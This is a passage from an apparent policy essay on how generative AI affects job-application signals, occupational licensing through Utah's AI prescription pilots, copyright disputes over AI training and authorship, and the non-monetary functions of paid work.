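Galdin and Silbert (2025) tried to answer that question in *Making Talk Cheap*. They used data from the same site on 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for signs that the writer had read and understood the advertisement. They used click records to measure how long each worker spent reading it and replying. Before ChatGPT, workers spent about a minute and a half on average, so employers had been able to learn something about applicants from even this modest effort.

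In that period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs that paid about $113 on average. By 2024 the same difference in score was worth about $15. Before AI, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote better ones and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After AI arrived, time spent still predicted a good rating, but the proposal's score no longer did, and employers can see only the proposal, not the time spent on it. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but the variation was much less useful to employers.

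Those results are measurements, although only workers who were hired have ratings. The findings about winners and losers come from a model. Galdin and Silbert used the data from before ChatGPT to estimate workers' ability and their cost of doing each job from the prices and effort those workers chose. They then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals and see only prices and characteristics such as reputation and country.

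In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have slightly higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers choose on price. Employers also can't identify them well from reputation and other visible characteristics, which together explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Workers who are both very able and expensive lose the most, with their chances of being hired falling by 24 per cent.

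Average wages fall by 5 per cent and workers' total gains from the market by 4 per cent, even though workers no longer spend time on proposals. Employers gain very slightly, because the savings on wages outweigh the loss from hiring worse workers. This complicates Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's prediction that institutions will repair the loss of evidence first, because evaluators feel it immediately. Employers may find useless letters annoying, but in this market they would have little financial reason to pay for a replacement.

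The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far. It assumes that employers learn nothing from letters, but Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks remained about half as strong as before. They also found no change in winning prices. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning price fell from $113 to $108 after ChatGPT's release, close to the fall in the simulation, but other things also changed over those years.

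Freelancer.com also has public reviews of workers, which most employers lack. When employers do have reviews, relying on them more puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Before ChatGPT, 71 per cent of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never won a job on the site, and a good proposal was one of the few things they could offer.

### What employers use instead

Many employers now rely more on assessing applicants live. *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications* (Kragh, 2026) reports that recruiters in Norway give cover letters very little weight and interviews more. *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in a tiny survey of 24 people who hire software engineers. Almost all the respondents' companies use AI at work, but respondents disagreed about whether they preferred candidates who showed skill with it. An interview without AI tests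 what someone can do alone, which may not be quite what the job requires.

Interviews also take time, so employers still need a way to shortlist applicants. After ChatGPT's release, the average job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 63 applications. An employer who interviewed every applicant for 20 minutes would spend 21 hours filling a job that paid about $108.

Credentials and work history are the obvious alternatives to written applications as signals of ability. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) shows mathematically that as applicants differ more in how easily they can produce a favourable application, the socially best way to hire approaches choosing on observable qualities alone. This disadvantages capable people with no degree and no previous job. Knowledge at Wharton suggests that applicants use personal connections, which are hard to fake but tend to belong to people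 who are already doing well. Using AI to shortlist applicants creates a different problem. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) finds that this bias holds whatever the candidate's quality.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows how adding a few work trials can reduce what employers learn about applicants. In its model, a company sells AI writing help to applicants, who can prove their ability with an impressive letter, a supervised trial or both. When trials are short, able applicants need very impressive letters to stand out, and they buy AI help to write them. Longer trials provide more of that proof, so able applicants need less help with letters. The company may then earn more by selling weaker applicants a product that lets them match the letters able people write without AI. Employers then learn less than before. The problem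 goes away if trials are long enough to deter imitation by themselves, or if several companies sell the same technology and compete on price.

AI can make some applications more informative. In experiments on hiring and start-up investing, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) found that giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent less accurate overall, but more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries, presumably because awkward English had been hiding their ability. An employer who reads application letters for facts may therefore welcome AI, but one who reads them for evidence of effort needs another source. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an inexpensive option, letting applicants choose between an AI evaluator and a human one. Stronger and weaker applicants choose differently, so the choice is evidence of their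 ability.

### What a licence is for

Patients face a worse version of the employer's problem, because they often can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one even afterwards. Governments deal with this by forbidding people to practise medicine, and many less dangerous occupations, without a licence.

A licence serves at least four purposes. It assures patients or clients that a practitioner is competent. It gives them someone to hold responsible, since a board can suspend a doctor who harms people. It helps maintain a profession whose senior members train the junior ones. And it limits entry, which raises the pay of existing practitioners. Few legislators would cite the last purpose to justify a licensing law, but it helps explain why occupations so often ask to be licensed.

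The evidence that licensing raises pay is stronger than the evidence that it raises quality. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages by roughly 15 per cent and cut employment by more than a quarter. Consumers valued the licensed services more, but only enough to offset about 80 per cent of the increase in prices. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Chiara Farronato and colleagues, 2024) studies a home-repair website where customers paid more attention to reviews and prices than to licences. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

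Neither study provides much evidence about doctors, whom every state licenses, and a customer who is satisfied with an electrician's work may not know that the wiring is dangerous. Licensing has sometimes clearly helped in work where mistakes can kill. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that early twentieth-century American laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by 6 to 7 per cent.

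The closest precedent for letting AI prescribe is letting nurses do so. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) found that tighter limits on prescribing by nurse practitioners, who have advanced training but are not doctors, raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16 per cent, with no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022), which compared nurse practitioners with doctors in 44 emergency departments for American veterans, found that the nurse practitioners used more resources and had worse results on average. Still, in 38 per cent of random pairs the nurse practitioner did better than the doctor. So a medical licence is a real but imprecise signal of competence.

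### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to test what happens when the prescriber has no licence. The state's Office of AI Policy can relax rules for a company for one to three years. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, says that applicants may face an ambiguous law or one that plainly forbids their product. They argue that the legislature probably didn't mean to block that kind of technology. Lessig would call this a latent ambiguity, because legislators who required a doctor's prescription never had to say whether they wanted patients to get the right drug, a doctor to judge each case, or a doctor to be responsible for mistakes.

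The first pilot began in December 2025 with Doctronic, a New York start-up. Its AI checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and can renew about 190 common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) explains that a human doctor must have written the first prescription, and that the list excludes painkillers, injections and ADHD drugs. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore.

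Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals loosens doctors' oversight in stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10 per cent. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing the AI's decisions.

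Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720. The reviewing doctor agreed with 655 and wanted more information about the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65, which left about 22 without a doctor's approval. The AI declined to renew the remaining 280 and referred them to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about 87.

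This is a fairly good record, but the test was easier than it sounds. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had queried, so the second opinion could only raise the rate of agreement, which rose from 91 to 97 per cent. Reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known the patient had it.

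On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The drugs are milder than many on Doctronic's list, but the task is harder in one respect, because Nolla's AI has to recognise when a rash is not acne, while a renewal relies on an earlier doctor's diagnosis.

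Stages like these are good at finding common errors. If a serious error affected 3 per cent of patients, the chance of seeing no cases in the first 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 500 patients, the chance would be about the same for an error that affected 0.6 per cent. Rarer errors could easily go unnoticed, and the weekly sample might be slow to catch them. If the AI treats 200 people a week, a doctor checks 10, and one patient in 100 gets the wrong treatment, such a case would take about ten weeks on average to appear in the sample. By then the AI would have mistreated about 20 people.

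### The doctor's name

The pilots therefore test competence better than the other purposes of licensing. Their handling of responsibility is stranger, because in Doctronic's later phases the AI will decide alone but the prescription will still name one of the company's doctors as the prescriber (Drug Topics, 2026). The Office of Legal Counsel said that a president could delegate signing a bill but not the decision to approve it. Utah's arrangement instead delegates the decision and keeps the doctor's name on the prescription.

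Doctronic has accepted that it and its doctors are liable for any problems the AI causes, so an injured patient would have someone to sue. Whether the patient would be paid depends on the company's insurance and on whether the company survives long enough. Discipline is harder to transfer, because a board can suspend a doctor for a careless decision, but it is less clear what the doctor did wrong if the AI made the decision and nobody asked the doctor to review it. The pilot won't settle this unless a case reaches a court or a board.

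The pilots aren't designed to measure effects on the profession. Their supporters hope to free doctors for complicated visits (Medical Economics, 2026), which would help where doctors are scarce. But trainees learn what an ordinary patient looks like partly from routine visits, and a patient who comes in about blood pressure tablets sometimes mentions a more serious problem. A one-year pilot would probably find no effect on training, even if a large one came later.

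The published figures also don't show whether patients take their medicines more reliably, which is the main reason for the renewal scheme. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, says missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting prescriptions. If that is roughly right, a slightly worse prescriber that people use could save lives. Pavelle also says that repeat use is "off the charts". That suggests patients find the service convenient, but it is weak evidence that they would trust the AI alone, since doctors were still checking its work.

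Medical bodies have objected from the start. The American Medical Association urged caution and wanted clinicians to remain central to prescribing. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the pilot only after it went live. State officials replied that they thoroughly vet each company's safety plan, and later set up a joint working group with the board. The board's complaint about consultation is reasonable because it would normally decide who is fit to prescribe, even though doctors have an obvious interest in keeping out a competitor that charges $4.

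If the pilots succeed, Utah will need rules for licensing AI prescribers permanently. An AI licence could assure competence better than a human one does, since regulators could test each new version on thousands of cases before anyone used it. But a fault in an AI prescriber could affect every patient who uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. Suspending the AI would also disrupt care much more than suspending one doctor while others keep working, because all its patients would lose their prescriber on the same day, perhaps in places that no longer had enough doctors to take over.

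## Copyright: paying for new work, rewarding authors and keeping culture open

Copyright, like a medical licence, raises prices by keeping competitors out. The owner of the copyright in a novel can stop other people from copying it, adapting it or selling their own edition. In many countries, this right lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Governments accept the higher prices because they think copyright does some good, but lawyers and philosophers have never agreed on what that good is.

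### Four reasons for one right

The usual American justification for copyright is that it gives people an incentive to create. A novel takes far longer to write than to copy. If anyone could print it, competition would push the price down to the cost of printing, and the writer would earn nothing for writing it. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights "to promote the Progress of Science".

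Many authors think instead that they own their books because they did the work. This idea goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who argued that people acquire property by mixing their labour with the world. American courts don't accept labour as sufficient. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in its alphabetical listings, however much work went into them, because they lacked even minimal creativity.

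In continental Europe, lawyers have put more weight on the idea that a work expresses its author's personality. French authors have "moral rights" to be named and to object if someone mutilates their work, and they keep these rights even after selling it to a publisher.

Copyright can also be a bargain with the public. Authors control their work for a limited time, after which it belongs to everyone, and readers may use its ideas straight away. As Lessig points out, critics may also quote from a book without permission, which helps authors as a group because people buy more books when they have better information about them.

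When only people could write, one exclusive right served all these purposes tolerably well. The person who had done the work and expressed their personality in it got paid, and the money helped to produce another book that would eventually be free for anyone to copy.

AI changes the arithmetic. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, trained models on the works of individual authors. Training a model and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81, about 0.3 per cent of what a professionally trained writer would charge, which implies a fee of around $27,000. If each copy sold earns $3, the writer has to sell 9,000 copies to recover the cost, and the AI's user has to sell 27. (The $81 leaves out the human effort of turning the text into a publishable book.)

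Someone who only wants more books might conclude that machine-written ones need hardly any copyright. A follower of Locke would probably agree that a person who typed a prompt has earned little, but would say the writers whose books trained the model have a claim on its output. If copyright protects personality, imitating a novelist's voice with a model may wrong her even if she never loses a sale. On the bargain view, cheap new books and machines that learn from old ones are both welcome, provided people keep publishing work to learn from.

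### Why some copying was free

Lessig described a similar split twenty years ago in the copyright chapter of *Code version 2.0*. His example was fair use, the American doctrine that lets people copy parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Lessig asks whether the law left these uses free because free access mattered to the public or because charging for it was too much trouble.

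Suppose a teacher wants to hand out a page that is worth 50 cents to her, but writing letters to get permission would cost her $20. She will never buy a licence, so forbidding her to copy the page would gain the author nothing. Now suppose software can sell her permission instantly for 30 cents. She should pay if fair use was a response to the cost of getting permission, but if it was a right of the public, she should still be able to copy the page for free. This is another latent ambiguity, which didn't matter while nobody could charge for such small uses.

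Lessig compares this with Congress's power over trade between states. In 1789 much trade stayed inside one state, so the states had an area of their own to regulate. Now that almost all trade crosses state lines, lawyers disagree about whether the framers meant to guarantee the states some trade to regulate or only to set a boundary that could move. On copyright, Lessig wanted to keep the free uses.

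AI training raises the same question on a much larger scale. A novelist who learned to write by reading 500 library books owes their authors nothing. That may be because learning ought to be free, or because publishers had no way to charge for it. The second reason doesn't apply to AI developers, because they have to copy books to train a model on them, and publishers can charge for copying.

### Machines and their users as authors

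The courts considered whether an AI system could be an author before they considered AI training. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a district judge upheld the refusal in 2023, partly because "non-human actors need no incentivization".

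The appeals court in Washington agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), but relied on the wording of the Copyright Act rather than on incentives. The act measures the length of copyright by the author's life, gives some rights to the author's widow or widower, and requires a signature to transfer ownership, none of which makes sense for a machine. The court refused to consider Thaler's argument that he was the author himself, because he raised it too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

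In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), the Copyright Office considered the harder problem of people who use AI. It concluded that someone who only writes prompts is not the author of the result, because they don't control how the system carries out the prompts. In one of its examples, the prompt described a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe, and the system produced the cat along with a human hand that wasn't in the prompt. People can still own what they add themselves, such as the arrangement of AI images in a comic. The Office saw no need to give prompters a further incentive, and warned that protecting large amounts of machine-made work could discourage human authors.

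The Beijing Internet Court had reached the opposite conclusion in November 2023. A man named Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, choosing prompts and adjusting settings until he was satisfied. A blogger removed his watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court decided that the picture reflected Li's intellectual effort and choices, and awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. It also hoped that protecting such pictures would encourage people to create with new tools.

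The American officials and the Chinese judges both appealed to incentives, but the officials wanted to encourage people who make things without leaving the expression to a machine, while the judges wanted to encourage those who use one. Nobody had to make this distinction before image generators existed.

Neither rule is easy to apply, because you can't tell from a finished picture how much a person contributed to it. In a case the Beijing court publicised in 2025, the claimant lost because he could offer only a later reconstruction of how he had made an image. Artists who want protection may therefore have to keep their drafts and prompts, much as Gilman would have students keep a log of their decisions.

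### Two judges in one week

In the United States, a developer that trains on copyrighted books without permission usually relies on fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies two days apart but disagreed sharply about the fourth factor.

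The first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned the company that makes the chatbot Claude. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, Anthropic had downloaded at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the originals away. Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

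The authors argued that Claude would produce many books that compete with theirs. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also lead to many competing books. He thought copyright was meant to advance original works, "not to protect authors against competition".

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this comparison because teaching children to write doesn't let one person generate countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought copyright was above all about "preserving the incentive for human beings to create artistic and intellectual works". AI could weaken that incentive through what he called market dilution. For example, many AI-generated romance novels could take a writer's readers without copying any existing book. He expected that famous authors would probably survive this, but that it might keep unknown ones from being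 noticed.

Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta because the 13 authors suing it offered hardly any evidence of dilution. He added that training on copyrighted books without paying would be illegal in many circumstances.

Both judges applied the incentive theory. Alsup cared about how many original works would exist, and Chhabria cared about whether people would keep writing them. A judge could treat these as the same concern when every book had a human author.

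A serious objection to Chhabria's theory is that a human writer who studies the best romances and then publishes 50 of her own owes nothing to the writers she displaces, so it isn't obvious why a developer should. The answer has to be that a developer makes actual copies and works at a different scale. But the scale creates another problem, because a model trained on seven million books would write romances about equally well without any one of them. The developer can therefore truthfully tell each author that her book did almost none of the damage, even though the books together caused it. In a preliminary report in May 2025, the Copyright Office supported the dilution theory but acknowledged that it was in "uncharted territory".

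The two judges did agree in rejecting the authors' argument that they had lost the licence fees developers would have paid to train on their books. Chhabria considered this argument circular, because any unpaid use costs the owner the fee for that use. If the lost fee counted as harm, hardly any use could be fair.

### The settlement and the headnotes

Anthropic still faced claims over the pirated library, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle them, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026, and calls it a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material. But the settlement is a poor guide to the price of training, because Alsup had held that the training itself was lawful. Buying a second-hand copy of each book for $10 would have cost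 Anthropic under $5 million, none of which would have gone to the authors.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against an AI developer on fair use in a case about legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of judges' opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors also write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in each one. The start-up ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from opinions.

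ROSS paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to train its legal search engine. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. A lower court found that the writers had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes.

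In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw's headnotes had a creative spark, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS ran advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms switched. The court was therefore protecting a publisher from a rival that had used the publisher's work to replace it, which is the most traditional case for the incentive theory.

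ROSS has a better case under the bargain theory. Its customers saw only the law, which belongs to everyone, and never a headnote. In April the same court had held in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website probably made fair use of privately written building standards that legislators had incorporated into law. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that the website was giving people "only what the law is", and that the standards' owner had failed to prove that it lost business. Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm.

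Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not cover a statement if there are only a few ways to express its idea, because protecting the words would also protect the idea. Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, which leaves them little room to be original.

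How far the ruling reaches is uncertain. The judges stressed that ROSS's AI was not generative, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, still published Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. That reading would contradict both California judges, and it seems a broad conclusion to draw from a case about a direct competitor.

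Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed differences between ROSS's case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Novels are more creative than headnotes, which favours the novelists, but a chatbot is a less direct substitute for any particular novel, which favours the developers.

The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026. In October, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, claiming among other things that it had bypassed technical protections. Lessig had objected to the law behind such claims, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, because it forbids people to break a digital lock even to make fair use of the contents. If the claim succeeds, publishers may be able to use such locks to block fair uses of their work.

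### A market with more books than money

A year after Chhabria found no evidence of dilution, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) provided some in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each through an AI detector and matched the books to daily Amazon sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

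Books with more than a quarter of their text written by AI made up 20 per cent of the sample but earned 11 per cent of its revenue. However, their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. The most successful sold 80,431 copies and earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

The number of books that sold in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so the average revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Some of that fall occurred because the sample contains only new books at first and then accumulates older ones that no longer sell much.

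A better test compares what books had earned by the end of their first 90 days on sale. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven, so the decline did not come only from weak AI books lowering the average. In the eighth, a group of fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, it rose by 35 per cent. AI had reached that group last and was least common there.

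That pattern fits dilution, but eight genres is a small sample, and a fashion for fantasy could produce the same exception. Self-publishing is also growing, with or without AI, and self-published American titles rose 38.7 per cent in 2025 to 3.5 million. Chhabria's version of the incentive theory is ultimately about whether people stop writing. The study can't show that because it measured sales, and many novelists wrote without ever earning much.

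The study also bears on authors' claims to the fruits of their labour. It looked for expressions that appear in at most five published books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Among top-selling novels, those with substantial AI text contained more of these expressions than those with no AI text, and higher-earning AI books tended to contain more of them. An author who recognises one of her phrases may feel that the model took something from her in particular, whatever the effect on the market.

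### What readers chose

The earlier experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether readers liked AI writing as much as human writing. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers chose between a human excerpt and an AI one without knowing which was which.

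When the models worked only from instructions and examples, readers who had trained as writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, but the 516 general readers preferred the AI's writing. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After that, the trained writers had a 58 per cent chance of preferring the AI excerpt on quality, and the general readers had a 70 per cent chance. The AI excerpts did even better on resemblance to the author's style.

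A 450-word excerpt is too short to show much about whether a model can sustain a plot, but the models tested were from 2024, and newer ones are much stronger. The detector caught 97 per cent of the ordinary AI excerpts but only 3 per cent of those from the specially trained models. If some Amazon sellers use models trained on one author's books, a detector will count most of their novels as human-written, and the study of Amazon sales will understate AI's share of the market.

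Readers who care only about how much they enjoy a book have not lost much here. But the readers in the experiment didn't know who had written what, so it didn't measure how many would still choose the AI's writing if they knew. Publishers seem to expect that some readers would mind. In 2026 Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it.

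### Volunteers who wanted to do it themselves

Copyright never gave amateurs much reason to make things, and Lessig worried that it would get in their way. In 2005, he writes, a record company demanded the removal of some 3,000 fan-made videos, which volunteers around the world had spent at least 250,000 hours making. He thought people had been free to sing and tinker for the love of it largely because the law was hard to enforce against them.

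In October 2026 another group of amateurs, who were decompiling old video games, got into trouble because other people were too free to use their work. Games are sold as machine instructions, and decompiling one means reconstructing source code that a programmer can read. In the strictest version, called matching decompilation, volunteers rewrite the code until it produces exactly the same machine instructions as the original. Doing this for a moderately sized game took several people years.

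The website decomp.dev, which opened in 2024, listed these projects and showed how complete each one was. On 15 October its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it would close. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that work that used to need a team had become almost trivial with AI. People were copying unfinished projects, using AI to complete them and releasing the results without contributing anything to the original teams. Encounter called these copies "hostile forks".

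AI helped people who wanted to run old Nintendo games on modern computers. But VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter told fans decompiling was primarily research, done by volunteers who loved the games and wanted to understand how they worked. Someone who has AI produce a playable version may understand nothing about the code. Like other proxies, the progress bars became less meaningful once they could rise without the work they used to reflect. A rising bar was encouraging when every fraction of a per cent took a volunteer an evening, but Encounter says that it has now become "a hollow numbers game".

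Encounter doesn't blame AI as such, and thinks careful people can use it to decompile games faster. But the volunteers had been able to publish half-finished code because finishing it was so tedious that anyone willing to try would probably join them, and they hadn't thought about how their openness depended on this. Keeping the code private until it is done would stop hostile forks, but it would also keep out newcomers.

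Commercial software has a similar problem. Koebler describes AI-written clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office that mostly work. Copyright covers a program's code but not what the program does, so a "clean room" clone, whose maker never looks at the original code, may be legal. Small game developers say people regularly steal their projects this way.

Lawmakers left software functions outside copyright so that others could compete, and established companies could tolerate this because writing a rival program was expensive. Whether functions should stay outside copyright when a program can be cloned in a weekend is another choice of the kind Lessig described. Users of costly software will probably want the law to stay as it is.

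### Paying for what

Most proposals for helping creators serve one of copyright's purposes much better than the others. The most popular with publishers is making developers buy licences, which respects ownership and pays people for work they have already done. But a licensed model can flood the market with romances as easily as an unlicensed one, so licences would not stop dilution unless the fees were large enough to reduce the output or reached the writers it displaced. Licensing would also favour developers that can afford the fees and publishers with large catalogues to license.

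A levy would be simpler. Germany has charged one on recording equipment since the 1960s, because people were copying music at home and nobody could bill them individually. A government could tax AI services in the same way and pass the money to creators without tracing which book influenced which sentence. It would still have to decide who gets the money. If a levy raised $100 million a year, an equal split among seven million books in a training library would provide about $14 a book, a token payment for past work that wouldn't support anybody. Splitting the money among 10,000 working novelists instead would give them $10,000 each and do much more for new writing, but a retired author whose books the developers used would get nothing.

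A right to opt out lets an author refuse, which a levy or a licence scheme run by publishers may not. Under a 2019 European Union directive, companies may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Opting out suits a novelist who would hate to see her voice imitated at any price. It does little for her income, because a model can learn to write thrillers from everybody else's, and it can't easily remove her work from a model that already exists. The Copyright Office objects that opting out reverses the normal legal rule, which requires a user to ask first.

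A government that wants people to keep making art can also pay them directly. From 2022, Ireland gave 2,000 artists €325 a week for about three years, choosing them by lottery from the eligible applicants. The payments did not depend on sales, so cheap competition could not reduce them, and the artists' work could in principle be free to the public from the start. But unlike general income support, a scheme for artists has to decide who counts as an artist. Ireland asked applicants for evidence of their creative work, and an official who reads a portfolio today has the same difficulty as the Beijing court in telling how much of it the applicant made.

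## Paid work: output, income and a place in society

Ireland's payments gave artists an income whether or not anyone bought their work. Most adults still depend on a job for income, and the job also serves several other purposes.

A job produces something people want and gives the worker a share of the proceeds. Paid work also provides governments with much of their revenue, including the contributions that pay for pensions and unemployment benefits. It gives workers some bargaining power, because an employer who needs them has to offer terms they will accept. It also gets people out of the house, gives them colleagues, and gives them an occupation to name when strangers ask what they do. Politicians who promise jobs rarely specify which of these benefits they mean, and until recently they had little reason to.

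If AI does the work, the product still gets made and may be cheaper, but the other benefits of paid work depended on an employer needing a person. For example, when an American earns $60,000, worker and employer together pay 15.3 per cent of the wage, or $9,180, towards public pensions and health insurance for older people. If the employer replaces the worker with an AI service that costs $20,000, it saves about $44,600, including its own half of the contributions. Corporation tax at 21 per cent takes about $9,400 of that. This is slightly more than the lost contributions, but none of it goes into the pension fund, and the former worker no longer pays income tax. If competitors buy the same service and cut their prices, most of the taxable profit disappears too.

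A machine can weaken a worker's bargaining power even if the employer never buys it. Suppose a day's work is worth $300 to an employer, and the worker won't do it for less than $100. The wage can settle anywhere between $100 and $300. Once a machine can do the same work for $150, the employer won't pay more than that. If the machine's price falls to $80, no wage suits both sides and the job disappears.

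### Marienthal

*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, is the best-known account of what people lose besides income when they lose a job. It describes an Austrian village whose textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues went there in the winter of 1931–32, when most families had nobody in work. They combined official statistics with questionnaires, family histories and extensive observation of people in the street. The villagers had far more time to read, but library loans fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly, stopped often and had trouble saying what they had done all day. Women, who still had households to run, kept more of a routine.

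Jahoda later developed these observations into a theory. Earning money is the *manifest function* of employment, the reason people take a job. A job also has five *latent functions*: it structures the day, brings regular contact with people outside the family, gives people a share in some collective purpose, confers status, and requires them to be active. Work pushes people into these experiences, which they didn't seek and might never have arranged for themselves.

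Marienthal can't prove the theory, because the villagers had lost their incomes as well as their jobs, and hunger could explain much of their listlessness. But it has an advantage over nearly all later research because hardly anyone in the village had a job, whereas most studies of unemployment compare people who have lost their jobs with neighbours who still have them. Being out of work together does not seem to have helped the villagers much.

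*The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, slightly complicates the theory. Employees reported more structure, contact, purpose and activity than unemployed people, students, homemakers and retired people. Even unskilled manual workers did better than people without jobs. But employees did not differ significantly in status from people outside the labour force, which suggests that some people, such as retirees, don't need a job to have status.

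### Work or cash in a refugee camp

Ideally, researchers would separate the effects of work from those of income by giving some people a job and others the same money without work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, with Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh. They explain that many of the refugees have nothing to do because Bangladesh bars them from formal employment and restricts their movement.

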